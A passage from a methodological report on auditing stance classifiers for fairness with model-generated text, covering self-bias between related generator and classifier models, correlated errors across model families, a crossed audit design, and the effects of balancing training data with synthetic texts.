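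Whether synthetic text is enough therefore depends on the purpose of the audit. Templates may well be enough to test whether a classifier changes its label when "gay" replaces "straight", and the case for collecting sensitive data is then weak. But to measure how often the classifier recognises support in texts that group B's members actually write, an auditor needs real texts to compare with the generated ones, and can cite the studies of dialect, opinion strength and fairness gaps to explain why.

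That argument supports using only a limited amount of real data. Auditors could help justify the number of labelled texts they collect by calculating how many they need to detect a gap of a given size. Cuatrecasas and Lewis Silkin describe a permission for providers and deployers, so a journalist or researcher who audits someone else's classifier would presumably need a different legal basis.

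## Auditing a model with text from the same or a related model

Many stance classifiers are language models, and others were trained on a language model's output. An auditor may therefore, knowingly or not, test a classifier on text generated by the same model or a related one. Self-bias is the advantage a model has on test material it generated itself. It matters in a fairness audit if it differs between the two groups.

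No study seems to have measured self-bias in stance classification. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which describes a method for auditing résumé-ranking software, recommends using one family of models to write the synthetic résumés and another to rank them, and says earlier audits had not systematically controlled for this. The evidence on self-bias comes from translation, exam questions, search engines and models that judge other models' answers.

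### Degrees of kinship

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three relationships between models: they may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or both may belong to the same family. One model descends from another if a developer made it by fine-tuning the other or training a new model on the other's output. Models in the same family, such as different versions of GPT, have a similar design and much the same training data. Most large models are also more weakly related, because their developers all draw on the public web and so their training data overlaps.

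In their experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote training data for small "student" models and then judged the students' answers. When GPT-4o and Gemini were the two judges, a student won 23.6 per cent more often under its own teacher than it did on average under both. The advantage was 19.3 per cent when either the judge or the teacher was descended from the other, 8.9 per cent when they came from the same series, and 2.8 per cent when they came from different series in one family. With GPT-4o and Llama, the advantage was close to zero even when the teacher and judge were the same model. These figures measure preferences between open-ended answers, whereas a stance label is right or wrong, so they are better evidence that closeness between models matters than of how much it would matter in an audit.

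### Four routes to an error

Kinship can distort a measured error rate through familiar style, shared stereotypes, labels that the audited model supplied, and blind spots.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, tried to measure the effects of style, content and labels separately. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote test questions in mathematics and language understanding. The researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models, then compared this ratio on the model's own test with the ratio on a human-written test. A self-bias of 0.10 means that a model with average accuracy on the human-written test scores 10 per cent above average on its own.

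To isolate style, they had each model reword the human questions. To isolate content, they kept the questions a model had written but used another model, o3-mini, to reword and label them. To isolate labels, they kept the human questions and used the tested model's answers as the answer key.

| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Total self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| From the model's style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
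| From its choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| From its own labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The parts add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, but labels clearly contribute the most. Having people label the generated texts should avoid most of this self-bias.

Familiar style is the most obvious way that using the same or a related model could affect an audit. A generator favours wording to which it assigns high probability, and a related classifier may interpret that wording more accurately than wording used by real people. The effect in the table is small, but it may be larger for political posts, which leave more room for personal style than exam questions do.

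The generator and the classifier can also share stereotypes about the arguments a group makes. Suppose both have learned to associate group B's support for a policy with religion. The generated texts supporting the policy cite scripture, which the classifier treats as a sign of support, so its TPR looks high. The classifier may perform much worse on real supporters in group B who argue from wages or rent, but the TPR barely reflects this because few of the generated texts make such arguments.

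Some evidence suggests that models share assumptions of this sort. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' deviations from human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65. Coming from the same company raised the correlation by only about 0.02, an increase not clearly different from zero. The study did not cover social groups, so it shows that models share judgements about people, but not that they share stereotypes about how a group argues.

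Using the audited model to label or filter the generated texts can directly inflate its score. In the running example, group B has 30 real favourable texts, of which the classifier recognises 21, and 75 generated ones. If the auditor keeps only generated texts that the audited model labels "favour", its TPR on them is 1 by construction, and its TPR on the whole cell is (21 + 75) / 105 = 0.91.

Yuan and colleagues prove a more general result. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives a text the label y. If model i supplies both the answer key and the answer in separate runs, the two match with probability equal to the sum of pᵢ(y)² over all labels. If model j supplies the key and model i the answer, the probability is the sum of pᵢ(y) × pⱼ(y). Averaged over a set of models, the first probability is never smaller than the second, because the difference between the averages is a sum of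 squares of the form (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))².

For example, suppose one model labels a text "favour" 90 per cent of the time and another does so 60 per cent of the time. They match their own keys with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.52, or 0.67 on average, and each other's with a probability of 0.58. These probabilities do not depend on the text's true stance. The result holds only on average, since the second model here matches the first one's key more often (0.58) than its own (0.52).

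A filter can also lower a score. In *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash filled in the question templates and was also one of the models tested. The developers removed questions that Gemini and at least one of three other models could answer without the video. This makes sense for a test of video understanding, but in a stance audit, removing texts because the audited model classifies them easily would understate its TPR.

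Blind spots shared by the generator and the classifier are the hardest problem to detect. If a generator has never learned that a phrase in group B's dialect expresses ironic approval, it will not use the phrase that way, so the generated texts will not expose a related classifier that misreads it. Comparing the classifier's results on different generated batches cannot reveal the error either, because every batch lacks texts that use the phrase ironically.

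Models share misreadings in a task that resembles stance detection. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On these items, 51 per cent of the errors were wrong answers of "contradiction", although only 16.5 per cent of all items had that label. If models similarly misread certain supportive texts as opposing, a generator with this fault might seldom write such texts when asked for support. Kohli did not test generation, so that step is a guess.

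### How kinship changes a fairness gap

Let k be the number of points that kinship adds to the TPR on a group's generated texts, and w the generated share of its "favour" cell. By the mixture formula, kinship raises the group's measured TPR by w × k, so

measured gap = gap without kinship + (w × k in group A) − (w × k in group B)

The next table applies this to a classifier with a TPR of 0.80 in group A and 0.70 in group B, ignoring every other difference between real and generated texts.

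| Generated share, A and B | Kinship advantage, A and B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 71% and 71% | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0% and 71% | none and 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0% and 71% | none and 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 0% and 71% | none and 0.20 | −0.04 |

If both groups have the same advantage and the same share of generated text, the errors cancel. If the auditor fills only group B's cell with generated text, the whole error goes into the measured gap. An advantage of 14 points then hides the disparity completely, and one of 20 points makes group B look better off. If the classifier actually treated both groups alike, an advantage of 10 points would create a seven-point gap in group B's favour.

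For the advantage to cancel, it must also be the same number of percentage points in both groups, which may be unrealistic. Suppose that familiar wording doubles the odds of a correct label in both groups. The TPR on generated texts is then 0.89 for group A and 0.82 for group B. Group A gains less because its rate was already higher and had less room to rise. On an entirely generated test set, the gap would shrink from 10 points to about 6.5.

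Demographic parity may not reveal the problem. If the classifier labels both stances in group B more accurately because the same or a related model wrote the text, the group's TPR rises and its FPR falls. On an evenly split set, these changes can cancel out in the group's positive prediction rate, as the TPR and FPR gaps of the unequal-error classifier did.

### Translation tests written by the translating model

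Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, examined self-bias in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language direction, and all three translated every text. The main directions were into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with little training data. For each text, the researchers ranked the three translations, with 1 as the best, and defined self-bias as

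self-bias = a model's average rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks

A negative value means that a model does better on its own benchmark. Because the measure is relative, if GPT-4.1 has an advantage on its own benchmark, that lowers Gemini's rank there and makes Gemini's self-bias look stronger too.

The experiment had three conditions. In one, the models wrote the texts and MetricX-QE, a separate translation metric, scored the translations. In another, people had written the texts and the models scored the translations. In the last, each model did both jobs. These are the averages for translation into English:

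| | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Model scored the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Model did both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When a model both generated the texts and scored the translations, its own translations ranked first on average. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound, but their figures fully support this only for Claude. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, doing both produced no more bias than scoring alone. These results aren't strictly comparable, because the human texts used to test scoring alone differed from the generated ones.

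The top row applies to a stance audit in which people have checked the labels, because the audited model then does not influence what counts as correct. The values in that row are the smallest in the table, between a tenth and a quarter of a place in a ranking of three.

Xu and colleagues attribute the bias partly to repetitive writing. Using a measure of shared character sequences, they compared each text with the five most similar texts from each model. GPT-4.1's Bemba texts had an average similarity of 37.8 to its other texts, which were on different topics, and about 32 to the other models' texts. The prompts had asked for varied topics, styles and lengths. Gemini got stuck repeating the same words in 22 per cent of its Bemba and Aymara texts. In translation, it removed such repetition from its own texts slightly more often than the other two models did.

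Selecting more varied texts helped somewhat. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers took the 50 least similar to the model's other texts and compared them with a random 50. With the separate metric as scorer, self-bias shrank from −0.21 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.24 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, while Claude's went from −0.05 to +0.05. But when the models also scored the translations, the selection did not reduce GPT-4.1's self-bias. An auditor could select texts this way within each cell, but would have to generate about four times as many as the audit needs.

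The bias almost disappeared when the models wrote in English. For translation from English into Bemba and Aymara, the figures with the separate metric were 0.02, 0.05 and −0.08. Most audits in this report use English texts, so whether the text comes from the same or a related model may matter little for texts in standard English.

A minority dialect might behave more like Bemba, because generators are less proficient in it and may rely on a few features. Dunlap and McCoy's finding that Llama used "ain't" far more often than human speakers, and GPT-4o-mini less often, fits this idea. But it is only a conjecture, since African American English shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with standard English, and a model that gets stuck in Aymara might not get stuck in a dialect of English. If the conjecture is right, kinship between generator and classifier would help the classifier with the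 dialect texts but hardly at all with the standard ones, so giving both groups the same share of generated text would not protect the audit.

### Small, negative and shared effects

In *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) had six models each generate data for six datasets, then tested every model on all of the generated data. They express each model's score relative to the average of all six models on the same data. Their bias factor is a model's relative score on its own data minus its average relative score on the other models' data. Of the 36 values, 14 are negative. The values range from −0.02 to +0.14 for classifying what a user wants, the task most like stance detection.

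Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that smaller models favour their own data and larger ones do not. Of the three model families, only Mixtral supports this, with an average of 0.061 for the smaller model and 0.016 for the larger one. GPT-4o had a higher average than GPT-4o-mini. For the larger Llama model, the paper reports an average of −0.095, but this is the sum of its six values. The correct average is −0.016, compared with about −0.04 for the smaller model.

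More recent results also conflict. In *MentalBench* (2026), GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B diagnosed psychiatric cases generated with all three model families. Averaged across the published figures, their scores were 0.3 percentage points lower on cases from their own family than on the others. *RankJudge* (2026), which ranks 21 models by how well they judge generated conversations, found a clear advantage for two models on conversations they had written themselves. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it had written the conversations and seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 had written them, while Opus rose from eleventh to third. The other models' ranks barely changed. Ranks do not show how much accuracy changed, and closely matched models can easily swap places, but an auditor cannot assume that newer models are free of self-bias.

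Negative values can also occur because a model has seen the human-written test data in training. Yuan and colleagues found that some models did worse on generated tests than on human-written ones, and a statistical check suggested that these models had seen the human-written questions in training. The same could happen with public stance datasets. A classifier that has already seen the real tweets with their labels will do unusually well on them, which makes generated texts look hard by comparison. This could hide a kinship advantage of similar size.

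Sometimes all models share a preference for generated text. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time, whereas people chose them 36 per cent of the time. Across products, research papers and films, the extra preference for a model's own text was only 1.9 points (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6). If classification works the same way, switching to an unrelated generator would remove very little of the difference between real and generated text.

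Search engines show a similar pattern. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared relevance labels from GPT-4 with human ones on 82 search queries, 31 of them written by GPT-4 or the older model T5. On two measures that run from 0 to 1, GPT-4's labels raised scores in general by 0.069 and 0.207. Systems that used GPT gained a further 0.032 on the first measure and 0.018 on the second, though the second gain could easily be chance. Systems that combined GPT with T5 lost 0.027 on the first measure.

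Rahmani and colleagues conclude that synthetic data distorts absolute scores more than it distorts comparisons between systems. That is reassuring for someone choosing a search engine, but a fairness auditor also needs the size of each gap to be accurate. If generated texts raise every classifier's TPR in group B by seven points, the classifiers keep the same order, but every gap is wrong by seven points and some classifiers may pass a threshold that they should fail.

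### A crossed design

Some generators write easier texts than others, so comparing a model's score on its own texts with its score on other texts does not isolate the effect of the model having generated them. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a benchmark for models that evaluate AI agents, three of the evaluators had also generated some of the test material. One was 9.1 points more accurate on its own material than on the rest, another was 0.6 points less accurate, and the third was 15.7 points less accurate. These differences closely followed how difficult each model's material was for evaluators in general.

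Generated texts can also be easier for every model. Gill and colleagues (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had language models write new versions of two reading tests. The new versions were often valid, but they were easier for language models than the human-written originals. An auditor who uses a single generator, as Elbouanani and colleagues did, cannot tell whether the texts are easier for all models or only for the generator and models related to it.

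The solution is to audit several classifiers with texts from several generators. Each generator writes texts for both groups, every classifier labels all the texts, and the auditor calculates the gap between the groups for each pairing of generator and classifier. In this invented example, X, Y and Z are three model families, and each number is group A's TPR minus group B's, in percentage points.

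| | Classifier X | Classifier Y | Classifier Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts by generator X | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Texts by generator Y | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Texts by generator Z | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The average gap is 2 points when the generator and classifier belong to the same family and 8 points when they do not. Using the same family therefore reduces the average gap by 6 points, so it helps the classifiers more with group B's texts than with group A's.

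Averaging over the whole table cancels differences between generators, which would distort the result for a single classifier. Classifier X has a gap of 2 points on texts from the related generator, X, and an average gap of 11 points on texts from the other generators, a difference of 9. But 3 of those 9 points arise because generator X's texts produce smaller gaps for every classifier. For classifier Z, the same comparison gives a difference of only 3 points, because generator Z's texts produce larger gaps.

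Żatuchin writes this kind of analysis as a formula. Applied to group gaps, it is

gap = overall level + generator effect + classifier effect + kinship effect (diagonal only) + noise

When the table is complete, with one related generator for each classifier, the estimated kinship effect is the average of the diagonal entries minus the average of the off-diagonal entries. To test whether the effect could be due to chance, the analyst reassigns the classifiers to the generators in every possible way and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. Three families allow only six assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. Four families allow 24 and five allow 120, so a study needs at least four families to get a p-value below 0.05.

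An auditor with one classifier to examine can use a smaller version, which needs a second classifier unrelated to both generators. Suppose that switching from generator Y to generator X reduces the gap for classifier X by 8 points, from 10 to 2, and reduces it for the unrelated classifier Z by 2 points, from 8 to 6. The kinship effect is the difference between these reductions, 6 points. Classifier Y would be a poor substitute for Z because its own kinship with generator Y would double the estimate to 12.

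The full design is expensive mainly because people have to check the labels. Five generators, two groups and two stances make 20 batches, which at 200 texts each gives 4,000 texts to check. Running five classifiers on them produces 20,000 predictions, which cost little by comparison.

Adding model families is usually more useful than adding texts. Żatuchin calculates that with five families and 200 trials per pairing, the chance of detecting a five-point advantage is 66 per cent. Raising the trials per pairing to 1,000 increases the chance to 81 per cent, while using eight families with 200 trials increases it to 86 per cent. More trials reduce sampling error but not the irregular variation between particular pairs of models.

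An effect on the gap between groups is harder to detect because both groups contribute noise. If each group's results varied as much as in Żatuchin's data, five families and 200 texts per batch would give a standard error of about 3.4 points. The study could reliably detect only effects of about nine points or more. A single auditor would rarely find such a study worthwhile, but a research group could run it once for a dialect and publish the results for others to use.

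If all the generators produce the same caricature of group B, the off-diagonal gaps in the table are wrong too, and comparing them with the diagonal will not reveal the error. Adding a row of real texts would help, if the auditor has enough of them.

### Why another vendor's model may not be independent

Choosing a generator from another company is sensible and easy, but two models may be related in ways that are not public. On one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published connection between them. An auditor who picked these models as generator and classifier would have assumed they were unrelated.

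Models with no direct connection also make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company developed each model.

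Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same among recent models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Three judges with errors this similar provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Across six leading models, errors were about as strongly correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Even using a different kind of model may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built to make decisions.

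Overlapping training data is one likely cause of correlated errors between models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests that shared web data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture may explain them. Models' forecasts can also be wrong together because an event was surprising. For the judging task, Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by how weaker models performed, and the correlation between leading models hardly changed.

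Combining strong and weak models gave more independent errors, with a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open models. But a small model may imitate group B less well, so it is probably more useful as an extra check on labels than as a generator.

Using two families to check labels reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why. If two models accept wrong labels at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a wrong label at the rate

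p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20 per cent of wrong labels and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8 per cent of wrong labels are accepted by both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this only to 8.2 per cent, and even independent models would both accept 4 per cent. In experiments that read true-or-false judgements from the internal activity of open models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Shared errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one method of reading the judgements, but rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent in a similar comparison using another method. A more accurate checker may therefore be better than a less related one.

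Mixing generators also reduces self-bias, because each model's own texts make up less of the test. Yuan and colleagues had their models combine ideas for topics, reword one another's questions and compare answers before settling on labels. In mathematics, these steps reduced self-bias only from 0.12 to 0.10. Pooling the resulting tests reduced it to 0.02, and giving more weight to tests that agreed with the pool reduced it to 0.01. But weighting by agreement also favours tests with faults that most of the generators share. If six of seven generators exaggerated group B's dialect, the one realistic generator would get the lowest weight.

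Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no human labels. For stance, the auditor would ask each model whether a text supports a politician and, separately, whether it opposes them. A model that answers yes both times must be wrong at least once. In their experiments with true and false statements, this kind of check exposed 30 to 78 per cent of the false statements that two models had both accepted in their written answers, after adjustment for a tendency to say yes. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which at least one model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. If two models both misread an ironic tweet from group B as opposition, their answers to the paired questions will look consistent, and only a person who understands the tweet is likely to notice the error.

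## Balancing the training data instead of the audit data

Adding generated texts to the training set changes the classifier and can change its TPR and FPR, whereas adding them to an audit set changes only the measurement. Wagner and colleagues used their generated stance comments for training, though to improve accuracy rather than fairness.

Suppose a developer trains a simple classifier on the 1,100 texts of the running example. One slang phrase occurs in 20 favourable texts, 10 from each group, and in 30 unfavourable ones, 15 from each group. The classifier learns to label texts containing this phrase "against", since that label is correct more often. The developer then adds 75 favourable texts in group B's style, which raises the group's base rate from 0.3 to 0.6. If the phrase is as common in the added texts as in group B's real favourable texts, 25 of them contain it. The phrase now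 occurs in 45 favourable texts and 30 unfavourable ones, so the retrained classifier labels texts containing it "favour".

On new texts like the real ones, the TPR rises by 33 percentage points (10/30) in group B and by less than 2 points (10/600) in group A. The FPR also rises, by 21 points (15/70) in group B and by 4 points (15/400) in group A.

### How unequal data move the decision boundary

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, work out when balancing the training data makes a classifier fairer. They define fairness as equal opportunity and measure the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between groups on the real distribution, whatever data the classifier was trained on. The classifier is given a case's features but not its group, so it applies the same rule to everyone.

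They start with unequal base rates. For texts of a given kind, let ω be group B's share of the real favourable ones. If the developer adds favourable texts from group B until the base rates match, the odds that a text of this kind is favourable are multiplied by

1 + (OR − 1) × ω

where OR is group A's odds of "favour" divided by group B's. In the example, OR is (0.6 / 0.4) / (0.3 / 0.7) = 3.5 and ω is 0.5, so the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, from 20/30 to 45/30. The factor is never below 1. An ideal classifier, which always picks the more probable label, will therefore label more texts "favour" after this kind of balancing, and neither its TPR nor its FPR can fall in either group.

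Whether the TPR gap shrinks depends on whose texts change label. Let f be the fraction of all favourable texts that switch to "favour", q group B's share of those texts, and b its share of all favourable texts. If group A has the higher TPR both before and after balancing, the gap shrinks by

f × (q − b) / (b × (1 − b))

In the example, f is 20/630, q is 0.5 and b is 30/630, which gives a reduction of 32 points. The gap shrinks only if q is larger than b, so group B must be overrepresented among the favourable texts that the classifier narrowly misclassifies. Ma and colleagues assume this, and also that enough favourable cases lie close to the decision boundary. Both assumptions are plausible for a dialect that the classifier classifies with partial success. They would fail if group B's favourable texts lay far on the wrong side of the boundary.

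Unequal group sizes can cause a TPR gap even when the base rates are equal. Suppose half the texts in each group are favourable, but there are 1,000 texts from group A and 100 from group B. A phrase occurs in a tenth of each group's texts. In group A, 30 of the 100 texts with the phrase are favourable, and in group B, 8 of the 10 are. Overall, only 38 of the 110 texts with the phrase are favourable, so the classifier learns to label such texts "against". If the groups were the same size, 55 per cent of the texts with the phrase would be favourable, and the classifier would learn to label them "favour". This would raise group B's TPR by 16 percentage points and group A's by 6.

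But group A's FPR would rise by 14 points and group B's by only 4, so balancing can narrow the TPR gap while opening an FPR gap. Ma and colleagues leave equalised odds to future work. For a stance classifier whose "favour" label could lead to someone being refused a visa, the FPR may matter more than the TPR.

### Full balancing and generator error

Full balancing fills every cell to the size of the largest. In the running example this takes 1,300 generated texts, and 54 per cent of the resulting training set is synthetic. Ma and colleagues prove that full balancing reduces the TPR gap if their assumptions about the boundary hold, the generator is accurate enough, group A is larger and has the higher base rate, and neither base rate exceeds a half. The running example fails the last condition because group A's base rate is 0.6. Full balancing would add 200 unfavourable texts to group A, which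 would push the boundary back towards "against".

They measure generator error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions assign to any set of texts. Each cell's error counts in proportion to the number of generated texts in it. The guaranteed improvement is then

improvement with a perfect generator − C × √(weighted error)

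Their definitions imply that C is at least 8√2, or about 11.3, so the guarantee requires a very accurate generator. If a perfect generator would narrow the gap by 20 points, the weighted error must be below (0.2 / 11.3)², or 0.03 per cent, for the formula to guarantee any improvement. A classifier could tell the irrelevant tweets described earlier from natural ones with only 54.2 per cent accuracy, but if that accuracy holds on new tweets, the distance between the two is still at least 8 per cent. The formula covers the worst case, so poorer generators may still help, but no one writing stance texts with a prompted model can rely on the guarantee.

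Ma and colleagues acknowledge a similar mismatch in their own experiments, where SMOTE worked well even though it is not guaranteed to meet their condition on generator error. SMOTE is an older method that creates a record by interpolating between two similar real ones.

Balancing equalises the number of texts in each cell, but even perfect balancing may not remove the TPR gap, because group B's supporters may still express support in ways that are harder to recognise. With more data and better generators, the gap approaches that of a classifier trained on perfectly balanced real data, which may be well above zero. Full balancing is close to optimal if all four cells matter equally, but the resulting classifier may be less accurate than the original on the real population, where some cells are much larger than others.

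In theory, reweighting the real records has the same effect as adding perfect synthetic ones. Generated records help more only if they include combinations of features missing from the real sample, or if the generator adds information from outside it. A pretrained language model does add such information, but its imitation of group B's writing may be stereotyped.

### Choosing how much to add

Because there is no particular reason to prefer exact balance, Ma and colleagues propose searching for better amounts of generated data. The search begins with no generated records and changes the amount in one cell at a time. For each candidate, the developer fits the generator and the classifier on part of the real data, then measures the TPR gap and the error rate on real records held out from both. The developer rules out candidates that raise the error rate by more than a set tolerance, adopts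 the one with the smallest gap if it improves on the current amounts by more than a threshold, and repeats the process. If no single change helps, the search tries nearby combinations before it stops.

They tested this on simulated data with 2,000 positive and 3,000 negative records in group A, and 1,000 positive and 3,000 negative records in group B. The table gives averages over 200 runs. The test records came from the true distributions, with equal numbers in each cell.

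| Training data | TPR gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 0.280 | 0.619 |
| Full balancing by reweighting | 0.236 | 0.735 |
| Full balancing with SMOTE | 0.214 | 0.756 |
| Adaptive reweighting | 0.167 | 0.731 |
| Adaptive SMOTE | 0.145 | 0.753 |

Full balancing with SMOTE removed about a quarter of the gap, and the adaptive version removed about half. Most of the reduction came from reweighting the cells. Adaptive reweighting, which uses no synthetic records, achieved 84 per cent of adaptive SMOTE's reduction.

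In another simulation, Ma and colleagues cut group B's positive cell from 1,500 records to 30, the size of the "favour" cell in the running example. Full balancing gave a much smaller gap than unbalanced training over most of this range, but its results became erratic as the cell approached 30 records. The unbalanced classifier's gap also shrank at that end, because it was now missing positives in both groups. They point out that synthetic records generated from the same few real ones provide no independent information about the population.

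They also used the COMPAS data, with sex as the group, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Full balancing reduced the gap, and the adaptive method reduced it further. None of their experiments used text.

### Evidence from real text and real records

In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) tested balanced training on text, using only real examples. They predicted which of 28 occupations each person had from online biographies, and compared true positive rates for women and men.

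| Training | TPR gap, points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 16.0 | 82.3% |
| Equal weight for women and men overall | 15.6 | 82.3% |
| Equal weight for women and men within each occupation | 9.7 | 79.4% |
| Equal weight for every combination of gender and occupation | 7.4 | 74.7% |

Balancing the groups within each label reduced the gap by more than a third, while equalising their total weight barely changed it. In a sentiment prediction task on tweets sorted by dialect, balancing within each label cut the gap from 31.0 to 21.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.6 to 74.0 per cent. A developer who generates texts should therefore set a quota for each combination of group and stance, not just for each group.

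Ronval, Nijssen and Bothmann (2024), in *Can Generative AI-based Data Balancing Mitigate Unfairness Issues in Machine Learning?*, used generated records but balanced only the numbers of men and women. Their baseline discards men at random until the numbers match. Their mixed sets keep all the real records and add synthetic women, and other sets are entirely synthetic. The generators include CTGAN, a neural network for tables, and GReaT, a small language model that writes each record as text.

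The next table shows their results for random forests on German credit data. The "own" columns use test records drawn from the same corrected dataset as the training records, so the test records for the mixed and synthetic-only sets include generated records. The "real" columns use a fifth of the original data, which was held out from the generators. The odds gap is the average of the absolute gaps in the true positive and true negative rates.

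| Training data | Accuracy, own | Accuracy, real | Odds gap, own | Odds gap, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, downsampled | 0.737 | 0.730 | 0.095 | 0.084 |
| Mixed, CTGAN | 0.739 | 0.760 | 0.075 | 0.054 |
| Mixed, GReaT | 0.747 | 0.760 | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| Mixed, SMOTE | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.102 | 0.039 |
| Synthetic only, GReaT | 0.772 | 0.695 | 0.116 | 0.033 |

The real test data provide only weak evidence that the mixed sets are better than downsampling. The test covers one sample of about 200 people, roughly 60 of them women, so a few changed predictions could account for the differences in the odds gap. In the repeated tests on each dataset's own records, most differences were not statistically significant. Ronval and colleagues report that the generation methods did better than downsampling on every measure, but only SMOTE did so on demographic parity. The parity gap on real data was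 0.013 after downsampling, 0.036 with CTGAN and 0.072 with GReaT.

The comparison also favours the mixed sets, because they keep all the real men while downsampling discards more than half of them. Reweighting would have been a better baseline.

On a second dataset, admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, the odds gap was 0.179 with either downsampling or GReaT. CTGAN reduced it slightly, to 0.160, while SMOTE more than doubled it, to 0.395. Together, the results do not show that generated data reliably beat simple downsampling.

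### Stereotypes in generated training text

Generated text can also make a classifier less fair. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers for each of 28 occupations. The model then wrote new biographies and was trained on them, and this cycle was repeated five times. In the main version, the model continued real biographies from their first 30 tokens (words or parts of words). They tested it only on human-written biographies, asking it to choose between the correct occupation and a similar one.

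The TPR gap between men and women rose from 13.2 points after training on human text to 19.4 after five rounds of synthetic text. For nurses, men's disadvantage grew from 9 points to 43. In a control that used human text throughout, the overall gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2.

The experiments also varied whether the model wrote from opening words or from three example biographies, and whether each round continued from the previous model or started afresh. All 20 synthetic rounds gave a larger gap than any round of the control. Each setting ran only once, so this consistency is more convincing than any single figure. A developer balancing a training set would normally generate text once, and the gap was already between 15.8 and 17.5 points after one round.

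Proskurina and colleagues stress that the gap grew while perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. However, they computed perplexity on each round's own training text, and generated text tends to be more predictable. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, is a better comparison. It barely changed in the first round, from 42.1 to 42.0 per cent, while the gap rose to 15.8 points. The gap could also narrow as the model got worse at its task. With example biographies and continued training, the gap fell from a peak of 18.8 points in the second round to 13.5 in the fifth, while accuracy at recognising occupations fell from 78.9 to 71.7 per cent.

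This finding shows that adding generated text can strengthen stereotypes already present in the generator. It does not test balancing directly, because the researchers equalised occupations but not gender within each occupation, and the model is tiny by current standards. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. When deliberately biased generated text was mixed into its training data, its accuracy at classifying biographies rose for men and fell for women. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that generated training text can also pass on biases that reading it does not reveal, so checking the texts by eye is not enough.

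### When one generator supplies both sets

If the same generator writes both the training and audit texts, the classifier is tested on a style it was trained on. Self-bias, by contrast, can arise without such training.

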